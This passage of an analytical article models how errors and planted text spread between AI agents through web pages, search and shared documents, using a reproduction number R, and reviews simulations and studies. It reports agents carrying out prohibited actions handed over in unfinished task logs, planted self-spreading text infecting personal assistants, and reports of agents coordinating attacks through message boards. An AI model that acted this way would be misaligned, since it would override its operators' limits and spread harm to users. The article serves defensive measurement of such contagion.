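The number of queries limits how far the error can spread. Suppose 200 instances look for help with Quillmere in each cycle. At an adoption rate of 0.2, at most 40 can become affected, however many pages repeat the error. Growth at R = 3 would therefore end in the fourth cycle, less than three weeks after the start if a cycle takes five days. Several copies of the error can also reach the same instance, which still counts only once. In Chen and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Flash, for example, tripling the fabricated sources only about doubled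 the number of affected answers.

Many disease outbreaks end when enough people become immune, but model instances don't build up immunity because every new conversation starts from the same weights. About 40 instances could keep repeating the wrong name in each cycle until somebody removes the pages or a correct page displaces them.

R is also only an average, and an error can die out by chance even when R is 3. In the agent's case, half of all first errors spread no further because their pages never enter the index. If each indexed page has exactly 30 readers and each reader adopts the error independently, a chain started by one error has about a 52.5% chance of eventually dying out. An operator who sees one error disappear has therefore learned little about R.

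R is much lower for dispositions. Earlier tests found that harmful documents changed a model's conduct on unrelated questions in about 1% of answers, and at a = 0.01 the same busy agent has an R of 0.15. An agent could therefore spread a wrong package name widely while a careless habit from the same page dies out almost immediately.

### One page with many readers

A page can cause harm without a feedback loop. If 100,000 instances read a page with an error and publish nothing, w and R are both zero, but at an adoption rate of 10%, 10,000 instances still repeat the error. The model's operator would see thousands of matching mistakes, just as with a loop, though they all came from one page.

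If affected readers do publish, and R is below 1, the total is

total cases = cases from the original page / (1 − R)

At the assistant's R of 0.02, the 10,000 cases become about 10,200. At R = 0.5 they become 20,000, and half of those come from later pages. When R is below 1, the loop accounts for a fraction R of all cases. An investigator who can trace each affected instance to the page it read can therefore estimate R as the share that read a page by another affected instance rather than the original. The estimate will be too low if the chain is still running.

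Text can spread both directly from one document and onward through later ones. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 30 people, each with a personal AI assistant, and planted text designed to spread in three of the documents they exchanged. The simulation ran for up to 60 time steps. In one run, 22 of the 30 infections traced back to a single document. Fourteen of those assistants read that document, and the other eight caught the text from later documents. Across all twelve runs, 53% of the infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents had the most readers in its run.

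Deleting the original page is a useful test for a loop. If the page just has a large audience, new cases should stop once search engines and chatbots discard their stored copies. In a loop, new cases continue because other pages now carry the error.

### What published models assume

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) come closest to the formula above in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. They write R as d × q, where d is the number of other sessions that receive an affected session's work before that session corrects itself or somebody resets it, and q is the chance that a recipient continues the unsafe plan. In the terms used here, d is w × i × r and q is a. They proposed the model after reports that OpenAI agents had coordinated attacks through shared message boards, but do not claim to have reconstructed those events or observed a complete chain.

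Wu and colleagues measured only adoption. They gave agents based on four models the log of an unfinished task, which ended with a prohibited action that another model had prepared, and told them to continue. The agents carried out the action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates come from 20 scenarios with one run each, and an agent that inherits a half-finished task is under much more pressure to go along with it than one that finds a web page. Wu and colleagues also warn that a one-step test can't determine R. Even at 95% adoption, the assistant in the worked example would have an R of only 0.19.

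Their model also differs from a search loop in that resetting an affected session stops it from spreading the error. In a search loop, a web page stays available after the instance that wrote it has ended, so restarting every agent would not remove the pages already in the index.

Wu and colleagues do account for spread between different models, which the four-factor formula misses. Suppose each affected instance of one company's model affects 0.5 further instances of the same model and 0.6 of a rival's, and the same is true in reverse. Each case then leads to 1.1 new cases, so the error grows, even though counting only own-model readers gives R = 0.5. The false news of Bard's shutdown passed from Google's chatbot to Microsoft's, so this route is realistic. An own-model R below 1 therefore shows that the model can't sustain the error by itself, but the error may still survive by spreading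 between models.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models agents that send each other messages and can reject a false claim before passing it on. In this model, adding connections raises R if each connection carries a fixed amount of communication. If each sender instead divides a fixed total among its recipients, adding connections doesn't change R.

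The researchers tested the first situation with six instances of grok-4.3, one of which began with a false claim. With two, four and five neighbours, the first instance affected an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 others. The adoption rate was one-third every time, so the increase came entirely from exposure. That rate was a result of the design, because the researchers displayed a reliability score for every source and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions. With five neighbours, the average of 1.67 was well above 1, but the claim never spread beyond the first step because every instance that would accept it had already done so. A high R in the first cycle is not enough to predict a large outbreak if few readers are open to the error.

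A threshold can also mislead because of how it is defined. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had three agents rate each other's answers and measured how far each one's preferred way of reasoning shifted. Liu summarises a table of these shifts in one number and treats a result above 1 as a sign of a cascade. But the table gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so the number is above 1 whenever agents influence each other at all. Liu acknowledges this. Without the self-influence, the main results fall from 1.30 and 1.50 to 0.30 and 0.50. Even the lower figures are not reproduction numbers, because they measure how far preferences shift, not how many agents are affected.

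| Model | What carries the text | Who reads it | What ends the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Handed-over tasks, shared files | Sessions that import it | Self-correction or a reset |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Documents that users exchange | Assistants whose users ask them to open it | Assistants leave it out of new documents, or no unaffected ones remain |
| Niu and colleagues | Messages | Connected agents | Rejection and correction |
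| Wang and colleagues | A shared store of posts | Every model, from a random half of the store | Nothing |
| A search loop | Public web pages | Instances whose search returns the page | Ranking, removal, competing pages, checks |

*Share-Borne AI Virus* gives the best measurement of R in this group. Early on, each infected assistant passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and R fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out. The researchers had optimised the text to spread and used an outside service to keep its wording intact. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong package name, has neither advantage, so these figures show what is possible between assistants but don't estimate R for such a mistake.

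### The case that the loop is serious

The argument from influence comes from Druck and Smith, whose simulations found that models cited articles made from their own answers far more often than other pages. In the most realistic simulation, the search tool also returned those articles more often than their share of the pool would predict, possibly because they match the query more closely. This would raise r as well as a. If pages by the agent's own model had an adoption rate of 0.2, instead of the 0.05 for other pages, the agent's R would be 3 instead of 0.75.

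But an agent can cite an article without adopting its errors, and the citation advantage appeared for articles that restated an answer to the same question. Guerra and colleagues found no such preference in ChatGPT when they tested live services. The argument is strongest for an agent that keeps answering the same question and publishing its answers, as a support agent does.

Yu and colleagues warn that agents are beginning to publish on their own, and that defences will have to identify agents that keep producing unreliable text instead of judging each page separately. R differs by a factor of 150 between the two worked cases, of which w contributes 50, a contributes 2 and r contributes 1.5. Publishing by agents therefore seems likely to change R more than any other shift in how people use AI systems. Many agents write where no crawler can reach, which reduces the effect because that text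 adds nothing to w × i. Extra pages on the same topic may also divide the existing readers among them, much like the fixed communication budget that Niu and colleagues describe, so ten posts about Quillmere could have little more effect than one.

The number of users affects both the number of starting cases and R. Wu and colleagues point out that a large population of agents has many opportunities to produce a rare mistake. If one answer in 100,000 contains a particular error, a million answers will contain about ten. More answers produce more starting cases but don't change R, so with R = 0.8 the ten errors lead to a total of about 50 cases before the loop dies out. However, more of a popular model's own agents also read each page, which raises R. Two companies whose agents behave identically could therefore be on opposite sides of the threshold because one has three times as many users.

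### The case that it limits itself

Other people keep publishing pages, which the simulations by Druck and Smith and by Wang and colleagues left out. Competing pages reduce r because each search returns only a few results. If a search picked five pages at random from the twelve about Quillmere, it would return any particular one 42% of the time. With 1,200 pages about a famous library, the figure would be 0.4%. Real search engines don't pick at random, but the comparison gives an idea of how much better protected a crowded topic is than a data void.

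Ranking can remove bad pages before any instance reads them. By the end of Yu and colleagues' experiment, BM25 gave erroneous articles less than a quarter as many top places as competent AI-written ones. If a competent page has the 30 readers assumed for the agent's page, an erroneous page would have about seven, and R would fall from 3 to 0.7. When only half of the pool was AI-written, erroneous articles got just over a third as many top places as competent ones, which would leave R at about 1.07. The same ranker could therefore stop the error or only slow its spread, depending on what else is in the pool. The ranker built on a language model let through almost none of the erroneous articles, but Yu and colleagues consider it too expensive for large search systems to rely on alone.

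Deleting a page shortens the time in which it can be read. If the 30 readers arrive evenly over 60 days and somebody deletes the page after 15, it has had 7.5 readers and the agent's R is 0.75. Deletion works only if it comes early and covers the copies. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one chain of infections stopped for more than 20 time steps and then resumed, because documents with the planted text were still in circulation. The near-duplicate filters that Druck and Smith mention would reduce the problem of copies but would miss pages that repeat the error in different words.

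Both simulations of repeated retrieval used the same question in every round, but real users ask different ones. A page that answers only one in three of those questions gets a third of the readers it would get if it answered them all. This slows the spread of framings more than the spread of factual errors. A list of the best libraries for beginners may not come up when somebody asks about speed, but a wrong package name is relevant to almost everyone who wants to install Quillmere.

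People also check things. Niu and colleagues include this in their model as verification before an agent meets the claim, rejection after reading it and correction after repeating it. The share of transmissions that all checks together must stop is

1 − 1/R

To end a chain with R = 3, checks must stop more than two-thirds of the pages that would continue it. With R = 1.5, they must stop more than one-third. A maintainer who catches 70% of the wrong commands before publication would bring the agent's R down from 3 to 0.9, so imperfect checks can end a chain. Druck and Smith point out that a detector that misses a few of a model's own articles could still let the model's answers narrow, since a single article can be enough. That may be true of the answers to one question, but a detector that removes 90% of such pages would cut R from 3 to 0.3, and the chain would still die out.

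The weakness of this argument is that human checks and publishing are not independent. The agents that publish on every run are mostly those whose text nobody has to approve, as with the Quillmere agent's replies to issues. A high w therefore tends to go with weak human checks, so the average amount of checking across all AI use is a poor guide to the routes that matter most.

### Which factor to measure first

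Measure w first. An operator can count it from publishing logs without running any experiment, and it varies more than any other factor between an assistant and a publishing agent. It also shows how demanding the other factors would have to be. A loop grows only if

r × a > 1 / (w × i)

For the assistant, w × i is 0.01, so the loop grows only if each indexed page affects more than 100 further instances. For the agent, two instances per page are enough. The operator can stop measuring the loop for the assistant unless the assistant's pages have exceptionally large audiences.

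Suppose 300 of the Quillmere agent's 500 runs last month ended in a public reply. If affected runs publish as often as the others, w is 0.6. If half of the replies are indexed and the adoption rate is 0.2, R exceeds 1 when at least 17 instances of the same model read each indexed reply. The maintainers may be able to rule that out for a library this obscure, because no page can have more of these readers than there are instances asking about Quillmere.

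If they can't rule it out, the next value to estimate is r, the number of readers per page. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants that read a document with the planted text adopted it 69% to 100% of the time, but a previously unaffected assistant came across such a document in only 18% to 55% of its reads. Exposure therefore limited the spread more than adoption did, as in the test by Niu and colleagues. An error in r can also reverse the conclusion. With the agent's other values, 15 readers per page give R = 1.5 and a 1,480-fold increase over 18 cycles, while 8 readers give R = 0.8 and near disappearance over the same period.

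The common ways of counting go wrong in predictable directions.

| Factor | Mistake | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|
| w | Leaving out answers that users paste into public pages | Too low |
| w | Counting pages that don't contain the error | Too high |
| i | Checking Google when the agent uses another search engine | Either way |
| r | Using server logs when chatbots read stored copies of the page | Too low |
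| r | Counting crawlers, or other companies' chatbots, as own-model readers | Too high |
| a | Testing with invented falsehoods that the model's weights don't favour | Too low |
| a | Counting every mention as adoption, including warnings | Too high |

Errors in the four factors multiply. If all four are estimated at twice their true values, a calculated R of 3 is really about 0.19, and if all four are estimated at half their true values, it is really 48. When an operator is unsure of several factors, a range for R reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. If the range includes 1, the calculation does not show whether the loop grows or dies out.

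An average R across topics can be misleading even if every count is accurate. Suppose an agent covers a hundred topics equally often, with R = 0.1 on 95 of them and R = 3 on the other five. Its average R is about 0.25, which suggests that errors will die out, but errors on the five topics will grow. The operator should therefore calculate R separately for data voids, starting with topics on which the agent publishes without approval and has few other pages to read.
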